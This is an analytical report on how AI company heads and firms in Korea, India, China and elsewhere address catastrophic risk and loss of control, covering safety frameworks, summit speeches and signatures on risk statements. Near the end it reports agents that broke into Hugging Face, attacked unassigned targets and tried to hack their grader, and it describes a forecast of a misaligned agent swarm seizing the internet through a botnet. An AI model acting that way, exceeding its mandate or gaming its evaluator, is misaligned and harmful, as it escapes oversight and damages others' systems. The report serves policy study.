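NAVER (2024) defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very close to the definition used here. It said this goes far beyond the effects of today's automation, and that its concern was systems that might escape human control as they advance. In a blog post that August, NAVER (2024) said the same result could come about without AI systems rebelling, if people hand too much power to highly intelligent systems or leave decisions to them altogether.

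To deal with loss of control, Naver sorted AI systems into three levels. "Hyperscale" systems needed no regular evaluation. "Frontier" systems, those with the best capabilities available now or in the next few years, needed one every three months. "Future" systems did not exist yet, so Naver left their evaluation schedule undecided.

Naver would evaluate a frontier system before the usual three months had passed if its performance rose sixfold. The company proposed to estimate performance from the amount of computing used in training. For example, if it evaluated a model in January and had trained a successor with six times as much computing by February, it would evaluate the successor without waiting until April.

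Computing power is a rough substitute for capability, since a model can also improve through better training methods. The quarterly schedule partly makes up for this, because even an improvement that needed no extra computing would be evaluated within three months. More importantly, Naver specified how often to look for signs of losing control but named no capability that would count as alarming and no result that would force it to stop.

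It was much more precise about misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons. The rules depended on whether a system had a general or a special purpose and on how strongly it needed safety guardrails:

| Type of system | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it | Hold it back until further safety measures are in place |
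| Special purpose | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

At Naver, a working group on risk would choose which problems to bring to the board, and the board or its risk committee would make the final decision. The company had a rule for withholding a dangerous tool from the wrong users, but only a schedule for checking whether a model might escape its owners' control.

### What Naver's chief executive said

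In January 2024 Naver set up a Future AI Center for AI safety that reported directly to its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Ha Jung-woo, who also ran AI research at Naver's cloud business, led the center's roughly 100 staff.

The subtitle of the framework's press release included "severe disempowerment of the human species". In her comment in the release, Choi instead said that HyperCLOVA X had proved that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect an AI system's safety as well as its performance. She wanted to build an AI ecosystem in which different regional cultures could "coexist securely". This was an argument for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country builds for itself instead of renting from abroad, and Naver was hoping to sell that idea to other governments.

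Choi's subject suits a smaller national champion, as Mensch's talk of independence suits Mistral. Unlike Mensch, she did not belittle the larger risk, and her company had just published a definition of it. One press-release quotation can't establish what she believes, because staff often draft them, and she may well have addressed the risk in other speeches or interviews. Ha's remarks matter less for the comparison because he led a unit of Naver, not the whole company.

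Even so, the company put loss of control in writing in its press release, while its chief executive talks about another kind of safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published safety policies for their most capable systems. Naver was the only one from East Asia. The list also included Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, whose chief executives do not warn of catastrophic risk either. Many people work on a safety policy, and a company may need one because it promised governments it would write one. A chief executive has much more freedom in choosing what to say in a speech, so speeches are better evidence of what the speaker wants the public to think about.

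### The replacement of July 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, does not mention loss of control. Naver now calls the 2024 text a "Beta" and says the new classification builds on the misuse risks in it, but does not explain what happened to the other half, which covered loss of control.

The new framework starts from services, such as search and shopping, instead of models. Naver sorts risks into nine kinds by combining whom it wants to protect (users, members of society and the businesses around its AI services) with what it wants to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). How strict it is depends on how sensitive the field is, how widely people will use the service and how much harm it could do. Sensitive fields are those that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats as high-impact.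 The new framework drops the quarterly evaluations and the sixfold trigger.

Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported Naver's reasons for the overhaul. Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, said the problem had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people. Some of those models now come from outside suppliers. Naver also cited the new law and its plan to build AI into all its existing products.

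These are sensible reasons for adding rules about services, but they explain less well why Naver dropped loss of control, since a company can check both its services and its models. Naver may have dropped it because it no longer sees itself as a frontier developer, in which case quarterly tests for human disempowerment would look out of proportion for products like a shopping assistant. But Naver is also introducing agents that act on a user's behalf, and it published the new framework in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins.

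The old framework is probably no longer in force in practice, although Naver has not announced that it withdrew it. The company's website still carries the 2024 document, which now names the AI Safety Center as the body that manages it. Naver founded that centre only in March 2026, so somebody must have updated the document since. The centre belongs to the office of the chief responsibility officer, whereas the one set up in 2024 answered directly to Choi.

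The nine categories could still cover some of the old concern. An AI service that helped someone make a biological weapon would clearly fall under life and physical safety, but a lasting loss of control in which nobody died would not fit any category. Naver has promised to look at risks that "need to be newly defined" as agents reason and act more independently, so it could bring the subject back.

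### Heads without a label

The comparison in Japan and South Korea relies mostly on one man and one company. David Ha and Llion Jones, two former Google researchers, founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Preferred Networks is an older Japanese developer. In South Korea, Sung Kim runs Upstage, a start-up that builds language models, and Chey Tae-won chairs SK, the group that includes the memory-chip maker SK hynix. Samsung and LG also develop their own models. These people have no label because their statements in Japanese, Korean and English have not been checked.

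| Head | Company | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masayoshi Son | SoftBank | Acknowledges, with one brief warning | "Very dangerous" without regulation, 2024; "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, October 2026 |
| Choi Soo-yeon | Naver | None | One comment on culture and safety, June 2024; other statements unchecked |
| David Ha and Llion Jones | Sakana AI | None | Unchecked |
| Founders of Preferred Networks | Preferred Networks | None | Unchecked |
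| Chey Tae-won | SK | None | Unchecked |
| Sung Kim | Upstage | None | Unchecked |
| Heads of Samsung and LG | | None | Unchecked |

Chey would be the most useful of them to add. SK hynix sells the memory that goes into AI processors, so his group profits from data centre construction much as Nvidia does. If he dismissed catastrophic risk as Huang does, that would suggest that AI hardware suppliers tend to dismiss it wherever they are based. If he warned about it, Huang's position would look more like a personal opinion.

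## Company heads in India and the 2026 New Delhi summit

Some of the contrast between Son, Mensch and Amodei may come from their different audiences. Son was talking to shareholders and a president, Mensch mostly to French journalists, and Amodei mostly to American ones. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 partly avoids this problem, because American and Indian company heads appeared before the same audience in the same week.

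The summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The series first focused on the existential risks of the most advanced systems, then broadened until AI's practical effects became the main focus in Delhi (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than diplomacy. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

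### What the Americans told New Delhi

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said on 19 February that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He admitted that this was an extraordinary claim and could be wrong.

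He named two grave dangers. The first was that openly available biology models could help people create new pathogens, which he thought only a society-wide defence could deal with. The second was that one company or country could control AI, which he said "could lead to ruin". By ruin he meant totalitarian rule by whoever owned the technology, rather than AI escaping its owners' control. He called alignment a difficult technical problem but did not say what would happen if nobody solved it.

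Altman's remedy for the second danger was to spread AI widely. He accepted that some things would then go wrong in order to avoid one thing going "mega wrong". If powerful biology tools spread too, one of the things that go wrong could be an epidemic. OpenAI also gains from wide use, and Altman said that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week.

Altman also said that safeguards were urgent and that the world "may need" something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate AI policy and respond quickly when circumstances change. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported this as a call for a global regulator, which is firmer than what he said. His own government opposed the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight in his summit address, Nolan reported.

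In the speech, Altman was already talking about pathogens and ruin seven months before his warnings of September 2026, which helps date his change of tone.

Amodei's keynote was briefer, at about five minutes, and only one sentence of it listed the dangers of AI, though he had published a long essay on them less than four weeks earlier. He was concerned about the autonomous behavior of models, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He offered to work with India, which had become Anthropic's second-largest market, on testing models for safety and security, but he spent more time on Anthropic's new office in Bengaluru, its partnerships with Indian companies and its work on Indian languages.

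Hassabis said even less about danger in his keynote. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said AGI might arrive within five years and have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He asked for humility, guardrails and monitoring but did not say what the guardrails were meant to prevent.

Hassabis was much more specific elsewhere at the summit. Telecom Live's *From India AI Summit stage, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis cautions everyone* reported that he named two main risks: bad actors turning useful technology into weapons, and autonomous systems doing things their designers never intended. He wanted countries to agree on minimum standards. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science* (2026) reported that, in a session on 18 February, he had welcomed the summit's timing because more autonomous systems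 were beginning to appear.

Hassabis did not address catastrophic risk in his keynote, although he has discussed it for years. One speech is weak evidence of a leader's overall position, so the labels given to Indian company heads below apply only to the summit.

### What the Indian heads worried about

Mukesh Ambani chairs Reliance, a conglomerate whose telecoms arm, Jio, has more than 500 million subscribers. He counts as a company head here because Reliance is building data centres for training and running AI models. Like Altman, who spoke on the same day, he worried that a few people would control AI.

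Ambani feared poverty and dependence more than tyranny. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026), he described a bad future in which computing power stays scarce and expensive, rich countries keep AI to themselves and inequality widens, and a good one in which AI is cheap and nobody is poor. He compared AI to the Akshaya Patra, a vessel in the *Mahabharata* that never ran out of food. He also saw promise in people creating, for the first time, human-like systems that could learn, move and produce things autonomously. Hassabis had listed autonomy among his main worries.

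"India cannot afford to rent intelligence," Ambani said. He said Reliance and Jio would invest 10 trillion rupees, about $110 billion, over seven years, much of it in Indian computing infrastructure. Like Mensch in France, he described a danger that his company proposed to remedy. For now, though, Reliance is also working with Google to offer Gemini models across India, a partnership that Hassabis praised in his own keynote.

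Ambani mentioned job losses only when he promised that Jio would prove AI does not take jobs away. Altman told the same audience that current jobs would face disruption and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI models.

The founders of Sarvam AI, a start-up that trains models for Indian languages, had different concerns. Pratyush Kumar said on 16 February that the global AI race took too little account of rural India. He said a villager in Maharashtra might feel very differently from a person in western Europe, and that the standard tests of AI models did not capture this, according to Business Today's *India must move beyond English to lead in AI* (2026). His co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, argued that a lead in model size or chip speed soon disappears, but that a country's control over its own AI matters for the long term and has to come from work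 at home, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

Kumar came closer to alarm at a separate event organised by the broadcaster NDTV. He said the technology was changing "much faster than institutions, countries can absorb", according to NDTV's *Rs 1,000 a month*. Amodei has a similar worry about the speed of change, but it does not amount to a concern about catastrophic risk. Kumar was also promoting a subscription service that lets customers build software by describing what they want.

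### Nilekani and Amodei on one stage

The most direct comparison at the summit came from a conversation between Amodei and Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the IT services company Infosys, which had just announced a partnership with Anthropic. Nilekani is best known as the architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. He only loosely fits the definition of a company head, since Infosys mainly helps other businesses use AI.

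The moderator, Rahul Matthan, brought up Amodei's essay and suggested that developing countries might weigh the risks and rewards of AI differently. Amodei partly agreed, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He thought the benefits might be greater there than anywhere else, because AI could help poorer countries catch up. But he said that everyone in the world had to worry about keeping autonomous systems safe and under human control.

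Matthan then asked Nilekani, as the father of a mature technology, to advise the father of an adolescent one. Nilekani said that getting AI to a billion people required trust, negotiation and guardrails, "which Dario mentioned", but he did not discuss what would happen if an AI system escaped control.

He then gave the gloomiest forecast by any of the Indian company heads. He saw a race to the top in AI and a faster race to the bottom. He expected a backlash if people got nothing from AI but deepfakes and higher electricity bills. He argued that the resentment of white-collar workers would wreck AI, as that of blue-collar workers had wrecked globalisation.

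Unlike Amodei, who fears the harm AI might do to people, Nilekani fears that people will reject AI before it has done them much good. He therefore proposed deploying useful applications faster. He announced a coalition, including Anthropic, Google and the Gates Foundation, that would share 100 tested ways of introducing AI by 2030. He gave the example of an AI service for farmers that took nine months to set up in Maharashtra and three months in Ethiopia. A version for animal husbandry then took three weeks.

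Nilekani was also more cautious than Amodei about the benefits. Amodei wondered whether AI might let India's economy grow by 20 or 25 per cent a year, and Nilekani replied that he would be happy with 10. Someone who expects AI to change less has less reason to fear it, but one good-humoured answer doesn't show that Nilekani thinks this way.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, also spoke at the summit. The Core's *Superintelligence to diffusion gap* (2026) reported that he agreed with Altman and Amodei that it is important to deal with safety risks. His current company, Vianai, is a California company, so he belongs with the Americans under the ownership rule.

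### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. The companies that joined include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The two commitments are voluntary.

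The first is about how people use AI. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reported that companies would produce anonymous, aggregated data to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Anthropic already published such statistics, as Amodei pointed out in his keynote, so this required little change from the company.

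The second is about testing how well models work in neglected languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it a first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy. Its stated aim is to make AI perform well for more people. Such tests might incidentally improve safety, for instance if they caught a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but complies with it in Tamil.

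Neither commitment covers extreme risk. They don't require a company to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control, or set a point at which a company should stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and other dangers "with greater urgency than ever", but that these had not reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

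Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, disputes the idea that India abandoned safety. In an interview with Carnegie Endowment, he described the group's work, including a Trusted AI Commons and guidance on governance. The working group is evidence that the organisers did not ignore safety, but it did not lead the companies to address extreme risk in their promises.

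Altman and Amodei both named grave dangers at the summit, yet their companies joined commitments that omit those dangers. Joining is therefore weak evidence of what a company believes, and Sarvam's participation does not show that its founders are unconcerned.

### Labels for the Indian heads

Ambani and Nilekani did not mention catastrophic risk at the summit, though both discussed the dangers of AI at some length and Nilekani had just heard Amodei raise the subject. The reported remarks of Sarvam's founders are too short to classify their views.

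Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, and Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the AI developer Krutrim, also have no label because their many interviews and social media posts have not been checked. Nilekani's statements outside the summit have not been checked either.

| Head | Company | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukesh Ambani | Reliance | Silent at the summit | Named concentration, cost and dependence, February 2026 |
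| Nandan Nilekani | Infosys | Silent at the summit | Named deepfakes, electricity bills and a workers' backlash, February 2026; other statements unchecked |
| Pratyush Kumar | Sarvam | None | Named neglect of Indian languages and cultures, and the speed of change, February 2026 |
| Vivek Raghavan | Sarvam | None | Argued for national sovereignty in AI, February 2026 |
| Sridhar Vembu | Zoho | None | Unchecked |
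| Bhavish Aggarwal | Krutrim | None | Unchecked |

### Whether the question arises for Indian firms

Most Indian companies do not build frontier models, so their heads may not discuss catastrophe simply because it never comes up in their work. Sarvam's comparisons support this. When it launched two models at the summit, it compared the smaller one, Sarvam-30B, with open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani.AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI Summit* reported. Google and OpenAI do not release the weights of their most capable models. BharatGen's new model had 17 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading labs.

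According to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026), Kumar judges Sarvam by how much of the knowledge needed to build a globally competitive model it can develop itself. A founder still learning to build such a model has little practical reason to plan for AI that outsmarts its developers, so the objection explains Sarvam's case well.

That explains Ambani's silence on catastrophic risk less well. His speech went beyond what Reliance makes to the future of all 8 billion people and who would control the world's computing power, so he could easily have included the subject. He also said that Reliance had a clear path to gigawatt-scale computing for training models. If Reliance does train models on that scale, the question of catastrophic risk will apply to him directly.

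The objection is weakest for Nilekani. Infosys deploys other companies' models in its clients' businesses, so it can be exposed to a dangerous model without building one. An Indian bank that uses Claude has to worry about Claude's behavior even though Anthropic trained it in America. Nilekani was also willing to discuss harms that Infosys does not cause, such as deepfakes. Connor Leahy never ran a company with a leading model either, yet he often warns about catastrophic risk.

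The setting may have had some influence on what they said. The Indian government wanted a summit about benefits, and Ambani, whose businesses depend heavily on the government's goodwill, called Prime Minister Narendra Modi its "guide, philosopher and leader". But Amodei also thanked Modi and still mentioned autonomous AI, and Vaishnaw said that countries must find collective ways to reduce the risks. Nilekani and Ambani could have mentioned catastrophe without giving much offence. More probably, they were thinking about farmers, electricity bills and foreign suppliers, which are closer to the daily concerns of the people they hope to serve.

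## Who signed the international statements on extreme AI risk

Altman, Mensch and Ambani spoke to different audiences about different things, so their speeches are hard to compare. Signatures are easier to compare because everyone who signs a statement endorses the same words. Between 2023 and 2025, individuals signed two widely publicised statements on extreme AI risk, and companies signed two sets of safety commitments.

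### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It said the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as it treats pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence called for no action. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, an October 2025 blog post, described it as a statement of principles that proposed neither a pause nor a law. Signing therefore did not require a company head to give up any sales or research, though it did associate his product with the word "extinction".

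The Center for AI Safety invited AI scientists and other notable figures to sign and verified them by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Mistral was weeks old when the statement came out and DeepSeek did not yet exist, but Mensch and Liang could have signed later through a form on the Center's website.

The table shows how many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were listed in October 2024 as chief executive or co-chief executive of a firm whose main business is AI. The Center lists signatories' employers but not their countries, so the table groups them by where their firm had its headquarters, except that it puts Google DeepMind under the United States because its owner is American.

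| Country | Heads | Names |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Kanjun Qiu (Generally Intelligent), Andrew Critch (Encultured AI) |
| Britain | 4 | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Connor Leahy (Conjecture), Marc Warner (Faculty), Karim Beguir (InstaDeep) |
| Rest of Europe | 2 | Peter Sarlin (Silo AI, Finland), Torsten Reil (Helsing, Germany) |
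| Japan | 1 | Ryota Kanai (Araya) |
| South Korea | 1 | Younghyun Chung (Corca) |
| China | 0 | |
| India | 0 | |

Fewer than half of the fourteen are American, and if Hassabis counts as British, the United States and China tie at five. The totals also depend on what counts as an AI company. Anant Bhardwaj of Instabase and Jack Kokko of AlphaSense run American firms that sell business software with AI in it, and including them would raise the American count to eight. Sanjiv Rai, the founder of Genic AI, also signed, but the list does not give the firm's location.

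Counting co-founders who were not chief executives would add eleven people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, including Ilya Sutskever, Jared Kaplan and Shane Legg, and make the list far more American. The table leaves them out because most worked mainly as researchers.

The American signatories stand out more for the companies they ran than for their number. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis led three of the most advanced labs, and Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Among the others, only Mostaque ran a company whose models were widely known. Reil, whose company Helsing works with Mensch's company, Mistral, endorsed a concern that Mensch dismisses.

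The heads of the largest technology firms did not sign. The Center noted in its press release that no leader from Meta had signed. At Microsoft, Kevin Scott and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed but Nadella did not. Musk did not sign either, although two of his xAI co-founders did. Mowshowitz recalls that Musk had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause that March, so a missing signature is poor evidence that someone doubts the risk.

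No head of a Chinese AI company signed, but at least five academics at Chinese institutions did. The best known is Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University and former president of Baidu, who signed as a professor. Another is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

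Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, and Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance, also signed. So did Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, which does not build models. People who work for Chinese state institutions and companies could evidently endorse a sentence about extinction, though a founder may have risked more by signing than a professor did.

The absence of Chinese developers' heads is also less striking because no head of a French or Indian developer signed either. The Indian businessman on the list, Alakh Pandey, runs Physics Wallah, an education company. The Japanese and Korean signatories ran small specialist firms, not SoftBank or Samsung. Some of the heads who did not sign may never have heard of the statement, since it was in English and came from an American non-profit.

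### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The list of signatories looks quite different when companies sign instead of people. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits the companies to managing severe risks, taking responsibility for doing so and being open about their methods. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, according to the UK government, they would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

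Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Cohere from Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. That made 20 signatories, 11 of them American and three Chinese. None was Japanese or Indian, and only Google DeepMind could be counted as British.

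The two governments had reason to want companies from more countries. Those that made promises at the 2023 Bletchley summit were mostly Western, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Naver and Samsung were signing at a summit in their own country, and Mistral may have found it awkward to refuse because France was due to host the next one. Governments also use official channels to ask companies to sign such texts, whereas chief executives had to decide for themselves whether to join the 2023 list.

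A company can sign even if its head doesn't believe that catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks no model will ever be dangerous enough to require stopping can promise to stop if one is, and expect never to have to. This helps explain how Mistral and Nvidia could sign although Mensch and Huang dismiss the warnings.

The signatures do show that these companies were willing to be associated with the subject. This matters most for Zhipu, a Chinese company that publicly accepted, in a text organised by foreign governments, that severe risk is a reason to withhold a model. Beijing does not appear to have punished Zhipu, and two more Chinese companies followed. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment hoped such signatures would help build an international consensus in the industry, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

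### Whether the companies published what they promised

The original signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let a government institute test their models before release, but three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in the same article.

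All twelve companies in METR's 2025 review of published safety policies had signed the Seoul commitments. They included nine of the eleven American signatories but only three of the nine from other countries.

| Non-American signatory | Country | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | Published June 2024; replaced July 2026 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published, according to METR |
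| Cohere | Canada | Published, according to METR |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Published by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Mistral | France | Not in METR's review |
| Samsung | South Korea | Not in METR's review |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Not in METR's review |
| MiniMax | China | Not in METR's review; signed 2025 |
| 01.ai | China | Not in METR's review; signed 2025 |

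The five organisations that METR did not list may have published something later, as Z.ai seems to have done. METR's review did not include Z.ai either, but by November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had found that Z.ai, like OpenAI, had published a framework and was still putting it into practice. Z.ai therefore probably missed the Paris deadline but eventually did what it had promised. Naver met the deadline easily.

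Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. The Institute found that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented theirs, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. In February 2026, Anthropic deleted its pledge to halt development, which is hard to reconcile with what it agreed to in Seoul.

### The Chinese industry's commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. It came from China's AI Industry Alliance, part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research academy. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English version.

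The signatories include nearly all the best-known Chinese developers: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.ai and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other five signatories are 360, Fourth Paradigm, Megvii, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. Moonshot is not on the list. The text describes these companies as the first to sign, which suggests that others could follow.

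The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about their models' capabilities and limits, and do safety research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says these promises closely mirror the Seoul commitments. That is true of the organisational measures, such as teams, testing and openness, but not of the treatment of extreme risk.

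The Chinese text does not mention extinction, mass death or biological weapons. Companies commit to testing large models' reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, where most mistakes would not be catastrophic. They also commit to defining "realistic safety risk baselines", which resemble Seoul's thresholds, but not to stopping if a model crosses one. The closest reference to loss of control is in the promise about research, which covers "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination.

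Only Chinese companies signed, so the list can't show whether they are more or less cautious than foreign ones. By signing, the companies run by Liang and Wu, who have both been silent on catastrophic risk, made general promises about safety. But a Chinese company would have had little reason to refuse a mild text from a state academy, so the signatures are weak evidence of what either man believes.

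According to ITHome, members of the China AI Safety and Development Association later launched an updated version, again led by the state academy. The state was thus encouraging companies to talk about AI safety in its own terms.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, asked for much more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". Anyone could sign, and the statement eventually showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

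Very few of the prominent signatories ran AI companies. The newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave two examples of AI company executives who signed: Emad Mostaque, who had by then left Stability AI, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also checked eight leading labs and found that Zhang was the only chief executive who had signed. Six employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their leaders had. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba had signed.

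By this count, one British and one Chinese company head signed, and no American, other European, Japanese, Korean or Indian heads did. The count is less complete than the one for 2023 because it covers only the executives the Institute named and the eight labs it checked, so heads of smaller firms may be among the other signatories.

Chinese scientists signed again. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua among the signatories, along with Ya-Qin Zhang, who had also signed in 2023.

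Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one. They need not have changed their minds about the danger, because the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build. Supporters disagreed about how strict the 2025 statement was. In a press release, Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Mowshowitz, who signed it, thought it would probably not affect AI development for several years if critics were right that superintelligence was far off.

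Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who opposed the statement, objected that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. He thought enforcing it would require a global body with enormous power, and that nobody could say how research would continue before superintelligence was proved safe. Mowshowitz and others replied that people can agree on a principle before working out how to enforce it, as campaigners did with child labour. Someone who accepts Ball's objection could fear superintelligence and still not sign.

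Zhang's signature is harder to interpret. Three weeks earlier he had said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to tie to a particular date, and that by 2030 it might surpass people only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025). A ban on something so distant and ill-defined would restrict Z.ai little for now. But he had also signed the red-lines statement, alongside Hinton, Bengio and Yao, as *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records, so this was not an isolated gesture. His rivals at DeepSeek and Alibaba could have signed just as easily but did not.

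In July 2026, Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a milder appeal that asked Washington only for help in building the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, Fortune (2026) reported. Heads of companies in Europe and Asia had little reason to join an appeal addressed to Washington.

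## Replies to Anthropic's September 2026 call for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and within three weeks company heads and officials in America, Europe and China had replied. Their replies are a rough natural experiment, because many people responded to the same essay at about the same time, and few people in the AI industry can have missed it. Signatures on international statements are harder to compare, because people can take months or years to sign and some of those who never sign have never heard of the statement.

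The essay followed two alarming events. In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear to colleagues. This is one former employee's account, but if he is right, American company heads are more worried than their public warnings suggest.

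### What Amodei asked for

In January, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind, partly because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer. He thought the main cause was that AI had begun to help build its own successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

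The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

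A botnet of that kind would be a disaster, but it would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if many people died or nobody could ever regain control. Amodei expected the damage to keep growing after that if models became more powerful without better guardrails. A company head could therefore doubt his forecast for 2027 and still think AI poses a catastrophic risk. It would also be possible to accept the forecast but oppose his remedy.

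Amodei also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that the labs would not know what to do with the extra time. He thought this objection had been right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. He compared slowing down at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

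His plan had three steps. In the first, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the lab kept its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

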